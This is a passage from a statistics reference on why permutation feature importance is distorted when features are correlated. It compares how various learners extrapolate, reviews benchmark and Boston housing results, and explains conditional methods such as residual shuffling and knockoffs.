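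Hooker and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks with 20 hidden units each. The main problem was that the standard deviation between the networks' predictions rose sharply away from the data, so a single network's score for $x_2$ depended heavily on which network the analyst had. Hooker and colleagues suspect this is similar to the large oscillations of high-degree polynomials outside the range of the data.

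### Why networks from different seeds disagree

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_k a_k\,\sigma(w_{k1}x_1 + w_{k2}x_2 + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function called the activation. During training, the adjustment to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that it multiplies. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the two weights into a hidden unit multiply the same number in every row and receive identical adjustments. Their difference, $w_{k1} - w_{k2}$, therefore keeps its random starting value for as long as training runs, unless the procedure also penalises large weights.

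The simplest case is a single linear unit, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training brings the sum of the weights to 1, which makes the predictions on the diagonal correct, but doesn't change their difference, $d = w_1 - w_2$. At the query point (0.1, 0.9), the unit predicts $0.5 - 0.4d$, which is 0.3 for a seed with $d = 0.5$ and 0.7 for one with $d = -0.5$. If each starting weight has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, predictions at the query average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The permutation importance of $x_2$ averages 0.063 over seeds, the same as that of $x_1$, and $x_2$ ranks first for half of the seeds.

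With the scatter of 0.05 around the diagonal, the data do determine the correct weights. Training corrects the difference between the weights more than 100 times as slowly as their sum, because the speed in each direction is proportional to the variance of the inputs in that direction. A network whose training stops once the error looks low may still have much of the difference it started with.

A larger network's predictions further out depend on its activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's prediction surface is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a straight line along any ray from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became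 nearly linear almost as soon as the ray left the training data, and straight lines fitted to them there always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

A straight line extends $y = x_1$ correctly if it has the right slope. Xu and colleagues show that such a network recovers a linear function if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin and the sample is large enough. Data on an exact diagonal cover only two directions. Linear regression needs only some scatter around the diagonal to identify its coefficients. Xu and colleagues note that their condition can fail when features are correlated, as in an image collection where camels appear only in deserts.

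A model's slope can also be right at the edge of the data and wrong further out. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with networks of 64 hidden units. A ReLU network keeps the slope it had at the edge, about 6, so at $x = 6$ it would predict roughly 27 instead of 36. Their network with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Their network with GELU units, which are similar to ReLU but smooth, also grew linearly on both sides, and at $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

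A network's predictions can also approach a constant away from the data, instead of continuing along a line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this as images or texts became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input. The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions, with some exceptions such as adversarial inputs. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms largely determined the output. For the worked query, the best constant is the mean outcome, 0.5.

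Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by pointing to their different settings. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, often with layers or outputs that keep values bounded, while a plain regression network with few inputs has no such bounds. Most tabular regression is closer to the second setting, though a table with thousands of columns may not be. The spread between seeds is easy to observe, and Shen and Meinshausen suggest training several networks and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

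### Two kinds of kernel regression

Nadaraya-Watson regression is the simple averaging method from the start of this reference:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a row's weight falls with distance. A very large bandwidth gives every row the same weight, so the prediction is the overall average, while a very small one puts most of the weight on the closest row. *On Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics with Side Information* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes both extremes for a slightly different kernel.

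The squared distance from (0.1, 0.9) to a row at $(t, t)$ is

$$(t - 0.1)^2 + (t - 0.9)^2 = 2(t - 0.5)^2 + 0.32.$$

The constant 0.32 makes every weight tiny, but it cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The remaining factor is a bell curve around $t = 0.5$, so the prediction is about 0.5. In general, a narrow kernel predicts the midpoint $(u + v)/2$ at a shuffled point $(u, v)$. This gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same importance, $0.5^2/6 = 0.042$. Their sum is the lowest possible for any accurate model of exact copies.

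Here "narrow" means small compared with the length of the diagonal but wide enough to cover several rows. With a much smaller bandwidth, the prediction is just the response value of a single row, and which row depends on the scatter in the data. Below a bandwidth of about 0.015, a direct calculation in ordinary computer arithmetic rounds all the weights to zero and fails.

Using separate bandwidths for the two features can improve the prediction. If the bandwidth for $x_2$ is twice that for $x_1$, distance in $x_2$ counts a quarter as much, the nearest point on the diagonal shifts to 0.26, and the importance of $x_2$ falls to 0.007. The scatter in the data gives an analyst some reason to prefer this setting, but it may barely change the cross-validation error, because $x_2$ is such a good substitute for $x_1$ on real rows.

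Kernel ridge regression uses the same kernel without the denominator. It adds up bumps centred on the training rows, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ chosen to fit the outcomes while a penalty keeps the function smooth:

$$f(x) = m + \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x, x_i).$$

Here $m$ is the value the analyst subtracted from the outcomes before fitting, either zero or their mean. Far from every training row, the kernel is nearly zero, so the prediction is close to $m$. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) shows that this function equals the average prediction of Gaussian process regression, a method that starts from a prior guess about the function and updates it with data. The fallback to $m$ is well known for Gaussian processes, and De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson (2020), in *What do you Mean?*, note that practitioners usually standardise the outcomes, which makes $m$ their mean.

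With a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel value between (0.1, 0.9) and the nearest row is about one ten-millionth, so kernel ridge regression predicts about 0.5 there if the analyst centred the outcomes and about 0 otherwise. Zero happens to be close to the correct value of 0.1, but it is much worse than 0.5 at (0.9, 0.1), where the correct value is 0.9. Nadaraya-Watson regression and centred kernel ridge regression agree at (0.1, 0.9) only by coincidence. At (0.1, 0.5), with a bandwidth of 0.05, Nadaraya-Watson regression predicts 0.3 and centred kernel ridge regression predicts 0.5.

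If the data lie on the diagonal and the kernel treats both features alike, neither method can be correct at both (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). Each training row is equally far from both points, so the points get the same prediction, but their correct values differ by 0.8. The mean squared error over the two points is therefore at least 0.16.

### Polynomial and interaction terms

Linear regression performs well on the worked query. With 200 rows and the stated scatter and noise, the coefficient of $x_2$ has a standard error of 0.07. The prediction at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.1, give or take 0.06, and the importance of $x_2$ averages less than 0.001.

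Adding squares and an interaction changes this, because $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ can combine into $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which averages 0.0025 on the real rows but equals 0.64 at the query. If the fitted function is $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with $c = 1$, it is off by about 0.0025 on a typical real row, far less than the noise, but predicts 0.74 at the query. An error of this size in $c$ would be normal, because its standard error is about 1. The importance of $x_2$ is $c^2/15$, or 0.067 for $c = 1$.

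Higher powers increase the contrast. The fourth power of $x_1 - x_2$ is more than 20,000 times as large at the query as on a typical real row, compared with 256 times for the square. A penalty on large coefficients limits this effect, but it favors small coefficients whether or not they are correct. Networks that multiply features internally behave similarly. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) finds that they extrapolate as polynomials of a specific degree, while ordinary ReLU networks extrapolate linearly.

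Nonlinearity in a single feature is less of a problem than interactions between features. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied almost exactly the change that shuffling makes, in which each feature keeps its distribution but the joint distribution changes. They proved that additive models, which sum one arbitrary function per feature, can extrapolate to the new combinations. Two-layer networks have no such guarantee without further assumptions.

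Their result requires a well-conditioned feature covariance, meaning the features vary by a comparable amount in every direction. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the variance along the diagonal is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the variance across it. This ratio is 19 at a correlation of 0.9, about 130 in the worked example, and infinite for exact copies. An additive model also gets the wrong answer if the true function contains an interaction, which data near the diagonal may not reveal.

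### How the errors turn into importance scores

The table gives the results for the worked example. The importance scores assume that the data lie exactly on the diagonal. The scores for kernel ridge regression are limits for a very narrow kernel, when almost every shuffled point is far from the data.

| Model | Prediction at (0.1, 0.9) | Squared error there | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
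|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.10 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Forest, 30% of trees follow $x_2$ | 0.34 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
| Linear unit, average over seeds | 0.50 ± 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, narrow | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Kernel ridge, centred | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Kernel ridge, not centred | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Quadratic with $c = 1$ | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.233 | 0.067 |

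All the models predict almost perfectly on real rows, yet the score for $x_1$ varies by a factor of eight between them. Under both kernel methods, the irrelevant feature gets the same score as the relevant one. Centring the outcome, a preprocessing step that few analysts would report, changes the kernel ridge scores by a factor of four.

When the two features are exact copies, $x_2$ is irrelevant only by assumption. When there is some scatter between them, linear regression avoids these errors, but only because the true slope is constant in this example, as it assumes. With a more complicated true function, the forest or the kernel methods could easily do better.

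### Tabular foundation models

Pretraining determines how a newer kind of learner predicts away from the data. TabPFN is a neural network of the same general type as a language model, trained once on about 130 million synthetic datasets. To predict for a new table, it takes the training rows and the query as input, without adjusting its weights. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with the synthetic datasets as the prior.

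In one test, version 2 of TabPFN received up to 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and made predictions for inputs between −4.5 and 4.5. Outside the data, its predictions stayed near the last observed outcome, much as a forest's do, while those of Gaussian process regression quickly dropped to zero, its prior mean. For a straight line, TabPFN's 95% intervals outside the data contained 93% to 98% of new outcomes, compared with 56% to 72% for the Gaussian process. For a parabola, TabPFN's intervals contained only 43% to 68%.

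*From Tables to Time* (2025) traces the flat continuation to the pretraining, which split each synthetic dataset at random into rows to read and rows to predict. The outcomes to predict therefore rarely lay outside the range of those already seen. Later versions behave differently. *TabularMath* (2026) tested version 2.5 on tables generated from arithmetic word problems, with test outcomes beyond the training range. Version 2.5 reached a median $R^2$ of 0.76, the only positive value among nine tabular methods, but gave the exact answer in only 7.8% of cases. Predicting the training maximum every time would have scored an $R^2$ of −1.67.

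These experiments test prediction beyond the range of the inputs or outcomes, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. When Zhang and colleagues used two features, their training points filled a complete grid, including the corners. If two features are exact copies in the training data, a Bayesian method whose prior treats them alike cannot tell them apart, so it must predict the same value at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), as the kernel methods do. To the extent that TabPFN approximates such a method, it would give an irrelevant copy the same permutation importance as the original.

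## How large the distortion is in simulations and in house-price data

Much of the early evidence on misleading permutation scores comes from genetics, where researchers use random forests to pick promising genes or markers from large, strongly correlated sets. Later experiments compared forests with other learners on the same data.

### Early simulations with random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated datasets of 120 rows with five features, one continuous and the others with between two and twenty categories. When no feature affected the outcome, every feature's permutation score averaged about zero, but the scores of features with many categories varied more from dataset to dataset. A useless feature with twenty categories could therefore score highest in a single dataset. Hooker and colleagues cite this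 study as evidence about correlated features, although its simulated features were all independent.

A year later, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, did test the effect of correlation. Their outcome was a linear function of twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. The sign of a coefficient doesn't affect permutation importance, so under the true function both groups of four have the same scores. The forests scored the correlated group far too high, especially when each split could choose from only a few randomly selected features.

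Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated this design with 500 datasets of 2,000 rows and explained part of the result. A tree's first split is chosen by evaluating each feature on its own. The correlated feature with a coefficient of zero has a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, because it is correlated with three features that do have an effect. An independent feature with a coefficient of −5 has a correlation of only −0.36 with the outcome. Many trees therefore split first on a correlated feature, even one with a coefficient of zero. When no feature affected the outcome, correlation between features caused almost no bias.

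Nicodemus and colleagues were not sure that the higher scores should count as a bias. Correlated genetic markers usually lie close together on a chromosome, so a group of high scores can help a geneticist find the region that contains the cause. But the same scores would mislead someone trying to identify which marker in the region is responsible. Toloşi and Lengauer reported similar patterns in 2011, but Hooker and colleagues complain that such findings kept reappearing without changing practice much.

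### The ten-feature benchmark

The 2021 journal version of the paper by Hooker and colleagues compares three learners on a simulated dataset with a known answer:

$$Y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

The features are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent, except that a Gaussian copula links $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and accounts for about 1% of the outcome's variance, so it is unlikely to cause a wrong ranking. For a feature with coefficient $\beta$, the permutation importance under the true function is $2\beta^2/12$, because a uniform feature has a variance of 1/12. This gives 0.167 for each of the first five features, whether or not $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated.

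Hooker and colleagues trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 rows. They computed permutation importance on the training rows and averaged each feature's rank over repeated simulations. For the forest, they also used Breiman's out-of-bag version. With independent features, all the methods ranked the features correctly, including the five-way tie among $x_1$ through $x_5$.

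At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression kept the correct ranking. The forest and the network both ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The published results are ranks, but they give a rough idea of the size of the error. The correct score for $x_9$ is 0.24, so a model that scores $x_9$ correctly and still ranks $x_1$ above it must overstate the score of $x_1$ by at least 44%.

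An error like this can affect which features an analyst keeps. Some selection procedures repeatedly fit a forest and drop the feature with the lowest score. They could keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which largely duplicate each other, and drop $x_3$. Dropping only $x_2$ raises the lowest possible risk by about 0.017, while dropping only $x_3$ raises it by 0.083.

Hooker and colleagues also plotted how the predictions for eleven fixed rows changed as $x_1$ moved across its range. The correct curves are straight lines. With correlated features, the network's curves differed greatly from these lines, even though each was an average over 50 networks. A forest's predictions usually flatten at the ends of a feature's range, which lowers the feature's score. The forest's average response to $x_1$ seemed to flatten less there when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, so the independent features may have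 lost more importance than the correlated pair did.

### What a larger sample corrects

In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8. They tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000 rows. With rank 1 as the least important, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ should share an average rank of 4, and $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ an average rank of 7.

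In small samples, correlation made $x_1$ and $x_2$ look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The pair's scores have to be about 56% too high, relative to those of the other three, just to equal them. The problem was clearest in the out-of-bag scores, as expected, because they are computed tree by tree.

Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, they reduced the pair's average rank, but never below 5. We would expect this if the problem comes from the empty corners of the square, because at a correlation of 0.9 almost none of even 5,000 rows fall there.

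### A rerun with a different result for the network

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the original benchmark with 2,000 training rows and 50 simulated datasets for each correlation. On new data, the linear regression and the network both had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which equals the noise variance, and an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The forest had a mean squared error of 0.12 and an $R^2$ of 0.85. Its excess risk was therefore about 0.11, which is about as large as the correct importance of $x_8$.

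At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary permutation importance rose for $x_1$ and $x_2$ only in the forest. In the linear regression and the network, it stayed close to its value for independent features. The forest result agrees with the original benchmark, but the network result doesn't.

The two teams used different software, R's nnet function and Matlab's fitnet, so their networks may have differed in how completely they had learned the linear function. Even very small differences in fit can change the importance scores. If a model gets every coefficient right except those of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which it sets to 1.2 and 0.8, then at a correlation of 0.9 the error adds only 0.0007 to the mean squared error, and $R^2$ is still 0.99. But the permutation importance of $x_1$ becomes 0.24, the correct score for $x_9$, and that of $x_2$ falls to 0.11, close to the correct score for $x_8$.

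The two scores average 0.173, slightly more than the correct 0.167. Random differences between networks can therefore raise the average importance of a correlated pair, even when those differences favour $x_1$ as often as $x_2$. The increase here is small, so the larger effect in the original benchmark probably also involved curved predictions away from the data.

### Two correct answers for the same benchmark

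The two papers also differ on the correct score for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Hooker and colleagues compare each ranking with the coefficients, which amounts to using the true function's permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues use the true function's conditional importance, which is twice the intrinsic importance. The two standards are the same when the features are independent. The table compares them at a correlation of 0.9, with the conditional values as published.

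| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance of the true function | Published conditional importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0332 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1756 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0438 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.1124 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.2400 | 0.2528 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.3750 | 0.3950 |

$x_1$ ties with $x_3$ under the coefficient standard. It ranks below $x_7$ under the conditional standard, despite having twice the coefficient, because $x_2$ already contains most of the information $x_1$ could add.

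"Inflated" therefore means something different in each paper. The linear regression gives $x_1$ a permutation importance of about 0.167, which is correct by the coefficient standard and five times too high by the conditional one. The model predicts almost perfectly on both real and shuffled rows, so this gap comes entirely from the two standards defining importance differently, not from extrapolation error. The forest's score is too high by either standard, but only the part above 0.167 is an error in estimating permutation importance.

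When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the permutation so that a feature's new values stayed compatible with the other features, the scores of the linear regression and the network nearly matched the conditional values. The forest's scores also moved towards the conditional values, but varied more.

The published conditional values for $x_3$ to $x_5$ and $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ are all about 5% higher than when all features are independent. Correlating $x_1$ and $x_2$ should not change these values, because the other features are still independent of everything else. Since the values all rose by nearly the same factor, a scaling error in the calculation seems more likely than separate random errors. The value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is less affected. An exact calculation for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.034, close to the published 0.0332.

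### House prices in Boston

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested three learners on the Boston housing data, where nobody knows the true function. They trained several models on 80% of the 506 records and kept the three that performed best: a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features, a neural network with two layers of seven units, and a random forest. The outcome is home value in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84.3.

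In the dataset, ZN is the share of residential land zoned for large lots, CRIM is the crime rate, TAX is the property tax rate and RAD measures access to radial highways. RM is the number of rooms and LSTAT is the share of poorer residents.

| Model | $R^2$ on test data | Top features under ordinary permutation | Effect of restricting the permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with interactions | 0.92 | ZN, TAX, RAD, CRIM | ZN falls from about 220 to 0.72, CRIM from about 95 to 0.65 |
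| Neural network | 0.85 | RAD, TAX, RM, LSTAT | RAD falls to about a quarter of its score |
| Random forest | 0.80 | LSTAT, RM | Little change |

The linear regression's score for ZN is too high to be a measure of the information that ZN carries. Predicting the mean price for every house, without using any features, would give a mean squared error of 84.3. Shuffling ZN raised the model's error by about 220, which made its predictions far worse than guessing the mean. CRIM's score of 95 is also above 84.3. After the restriction, both features had very low scores, and RAD and TAX became the most important.

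The interaction terms are the likely cause. Shuffling ZN creates neighbourhoods with many large lots and a lot of crime, the improbable combination that Mase and colleagues mention. An interaction term is the product of two features. If at least one of the two is small in nearly every real row, those rows barely constrain the term's coefficient, but the term can dominate the prediction when both are large. The model has 78 such terms, one for each pair of its 13 features, and had only about 400 training rows to estimate them.

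Some of the drop from 220 to 0.72 may not be extrapolation error, because restricted permutation also measures a different quantity. But in a linear model without interactions, this difference alone could produce such a drop only if the other features explained 99.7% of the variance of ZN. The distribution of the model's predictions also points to extrapolation, since it had a long, heavy tail under ordinary permutation that the restriction removed.

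The size of the distortion is still uncertain, because a second restricted method gave ZN a score of 54, about a quarter of the original 220 but 75 times the 0.72 from the first method. Both methods are meant to keep the new values of ZN compatible with the other features, so at least one of them either did this poorly or left the model's predictions very unstable. We can safely say that 220 is too high, but not that 0.72 is exactly right.

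### A SHAP value of 448 for a cheap house

SHAP values for the same linear regression had similar problems. SHAP algorithms often replace some of a house's features with those of other houses, which can create unrealistic combinations, as shuffling does. Borgonovo and colleagues found SHAP values as high as 448 for TAX and as low as about −400 for RAD.

The value of 448 belongs to house 63, which had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0. Taken literally, the tax rate added $448,000 to the prediction for a house worth $8,800. A house's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. For house 63 that difference is about −17, so the SHAP values of the other features must add up to about −465.

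One of the predictions behind this score was −1,000, which is a price of minus one million dollars. The model's prediction for the real house was off by only $2,800, so an analyst who checked only that prediction would have had no reason to suspect the explanation.

### Why no learner is always the safest

Linear regression gave the most reliable permutation scores in the ten-feature benchmark and the least reliable ones for Boston. It did well in the benchmark because the true function there is linear and the model has no interaction terms. A plain linear regression on the Boston data would avoid the unstable products, but it would also miss real curves and interactions. Parr and colleagues fitted one, and its $R^2$ was only 0.73.

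The forest had the opposite results. In the benchmark it overstated the importance of the correlated pair, because its trees average outcomes from the wrong parts of the data. On the Boston data, the same averaging protected it from extreme errors. A forest can't predict a price below the lowest one in its training data, so it couldn't have produced the prediction of −1,000, though its importance scores can still be wrong within that limit.

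Results for neural networks are less consistent. Networks overstated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the original benchmark but not in the rerun, and on the Boston data one gave RAD about four times its restricted score. Hooker and colleagues argue that large errors require both correlated features and a flexible learner. The rerun suggests that this combination isn't always enough, since its flexible network scored the correlated pair almost correctly.

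Test accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose a learner either. The most accurate learners in the rerun had the smallest errors in permutation importance, but on the Boston data the most accurate model had by far the largest. Restricting the permutation didn't make the Boston models agree. The linear regression and the network both ranked RAD and TAX highest, while the forest ranked LSTAT and RM highest, as Parr and colleagues' forest had.

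## Drawing replacement values from the conditional distribution

The two restricted methods gave the large-lot share very different scores on the Boston data, 0.72 and 54. Both are meant to draw replacement values from the feature's conditional distribution. True conditional draws would keep the altered rows where there is data. But nobody knows the conditional distribution of real features, and the two methods estimate it under different assumptions.

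### Shuffling only what the other features cannot predict

The simplest method for continuous features is *residual shuffling*, which needs one extra model per feature:

1. Fit a model that predicts feature $j$ from the other features.
2. For each row, subtract the predicted value from the actual one. The difference is the row's residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its own predicted value.
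5. Compute the loss of the original prediction model on the altered rows, without retraining, and subtract its loss on the real rows.

Take flats 1, 3 and 5 from the heating example, where the fitted model is 4 × rooms + 2 × radiators. Suppose a second model, fitted to other flats, predicts one radiator per room.

| Flat | Rooms | Radiators | Predicted radiators | Residual | Shuffled residual | New radiators | Cost | New prediction | New squared error |
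|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | +1 | 6 | 29 | 32 | 9 |

The mean squared error rises from 2/3 to 14/3, so the score is 4. Shuffling the radiator counts themselves in the same order would give a score of 12. The two scores average 2.7 and 8 over all six possible orders.

The lower score still describes the fitted model. The conditional importance of radiators is positive here, even though their LOCO importance is zero, as it was for all five flats.

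### Why residual shuffling can leave the support

The last flat in the table now has six radiators, more than any of the five flats in the original example. Residual shuffling can produce such values because it treats the residuals of all rows as interchangeable. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, state the assumption behind this:

$$X_j = \nu_j(X_{-j}) + \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \text{ independent of } X_{-j}.$$

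The assumption means that the other features can shift the centre of feature $j$'s distribution but cannot change its spread or shape. Gaussian features satisfy this. If the assumption holds and the model for $\nu_j$ becomes accurate as the data grow, the shuffled values approach true conditional draws.

Borgonovo and colleagues show a case where adding another row's residual to the predicted value fails. Two features are uniform between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian copula links them with a correlation of 0.95. When $x_2$ is 0.5, $x_1$ can easily be 0.62, which is a residual of 0.12. When $x_2$ is 0.99, the predicted value of $x_1$ is about 0.98, and real values differ from it by only about 0.01. If this second row receives the residual of 0.12, its $x_1$ becomes about 1.10, which is outside the feature's range.

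Residual shuffling is sometimes no better than ordinary permutation. Suppose $x_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Given $x_2$, $x_1$ is either $\sqrt{x_2}$ or $-\sqrt{x_2}$ with equal probability, so the best prediction of $x_1$ is always zero. The residuals are then the values of $x_1$ themselves, so shuffling them is the same as permuting $x_1$.

### Shuffling on Gaussian scores

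Borgonovo and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each value of each feature with its *Gaussian score*, the value with the same rank in a standard Gaussian distribution. The median becomes 0, and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the scores of feature $j$ from the scores of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back.
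4. Convert each new score into the value of feature $j$ that has the same rank.

In the uniform example, $x_2 = 0.99$ has a score of 2.33, and the predicted score for $x_1$ is 2.21. The residual from the middle of the data is 0.31 on this scale. Adding this to the predicted score gives 2.52, which converts back to $x_1 = 0.994$. This value is inside the range and typical of real rows with such a high $x_2$. Converting back can't produce a value outside the observed range, because even an extreme score maps to the largest or smallest observed value.

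Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula. The scores are then jointly Gaussian, so their residuals satisfy the assumption that Reyero Lobo and colleagues state.

If the features do not have a Gaussian copula, the method keeps each feature within its own range but can still create impossible combinations. In the example with $x_2 = x_1^2$, the score of $x_1$ is symmetric around zero for every value of $x_2$, so the method again amounts to ordinary permutation.

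### Cells and generative models

Another approach is to shuffle the feature only among similar rows. Strobl and colleagues introduced this for random forests in 2008, with a method that divides the data into cells at the forest's split points and permutes the feature within each cell. A later version, which Blesch and colleagues included in their tests, grows a separate tree to find subgroups with similar feature distributions. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) offer a variant that predicts feature $j$ with a forest and draws the new value from the training values in the row's leaf.

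All of these assume that the feature is nearly independent of the others within a cell. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, uniform between 0 and 1, and the model predicts $x_1$. The true conditional importance of $x_1$ is zero, but its permutation importance is 0.167. Shuffling within four equal cells gives 0.010, and within ten cells 0.0017. Narrower cells are better, but each needs enough rows to shuffle. Cutting ten features into four parts each would create about a million cells, so in practice the cells have to come from a tree with a few cuts that matter.

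Generative models estimate the whole conditional distribution and draw new values from it. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025), a later paper with Blesch as first author, uses an adversarial random forest, which learns to generate realistic synthetic rows, including rows that mix numbers and categories. The R package *xplainfi* includes this sampler, a Gaussian sampler, and one based on conditional inference trees. According to its documentation, the adversarial forest takes more computation.

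### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is a synthetic copy of a feature, generated without looking at the outcome. Knockoffs are valid if swapping any group of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged. A row with one feature replaced by its knockoff therefore has the same distribution as a real row. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting false discoveries, and later used them in importance scores.

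Blesch and colleagues (2022) compare three ways to generate knockoffs. Gaussian knockoffs match the means and covariances of the features. Deep knockoffs come from a neural network trained to pass the swapping test. Sequential knockoffs model one feature at a time with penalised regression, using a Gaussian distribution for numeric features and a multinomial distribution for categorical ones. Borgonovo and colleagues generate their Gaussian knockoffs on the Gaussian-score scale described above.

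Knockoff scores can differ from conditional importance even when the knockoffs are valid, because a knockoff may depend on the original value in a way that a fresh conditional draw does not. For example, if two standardised Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, a conditional draw of $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.25 with the original and gives a score of 1.5. A knockoff that is uncorrelated with the original also passes the swapping test, but gives a score of 2. The difference is often small. When the features have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional draw gives 0.38 and the knockoff gives 0.40.

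### How the methods compare

Chamma and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of residual shuffling. They used a neural network to predict the outcome and a random forest to predict each feature. To test whether a feature's importance is zero, they divided its mean score by the score's estimated standard deviation. One simulation had 300 rows and 100 Gaussian features in ten correlated blocks, and only five features affected the outcome.

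Ordinary permutation and residual shuffling separated relevant from irrelevant features equally well. But as the correlation within blocks rose from 0 to 0.8, permutation flagged too many irrelevant features as significant, while residual shuffling kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. This happens because a fitted model gives an irrelevant feature a small coefficient, and errors in the coefficients of related features compensate for it on real rows. Permuting the feature breaks this compensation, so its score would be positive even on a huge test set.

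Chamma and colleagues then compared nine methods on 1,000 rows with 50 features, using five formulas for the outcome. Residual shuffling, LOCO and a knockoff method all controlled false positives. Strobl and colleagues' conditional permutation did so less consistently. In real brain and social data from 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers, 66 brain measurements were important for predicting age under ordinary permutation, but 16 of them were not under residual shuffling. False positives caused by correlated measurements are a plausible explanation, though nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant.

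Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out a gap in the theory behind the test. If a feature is irrelevant, a well-trained model's predictions hardly depend on it, so the score and its standard deviation both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow the Gaussian distribution that the test assumes. They correct the variance to fix this. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that ordinary t-tests fail for the same reason. In the simulations by Chamma and colleagues, the p-values were close to correct and slightly conservative, so the flaw may matter little in practice.

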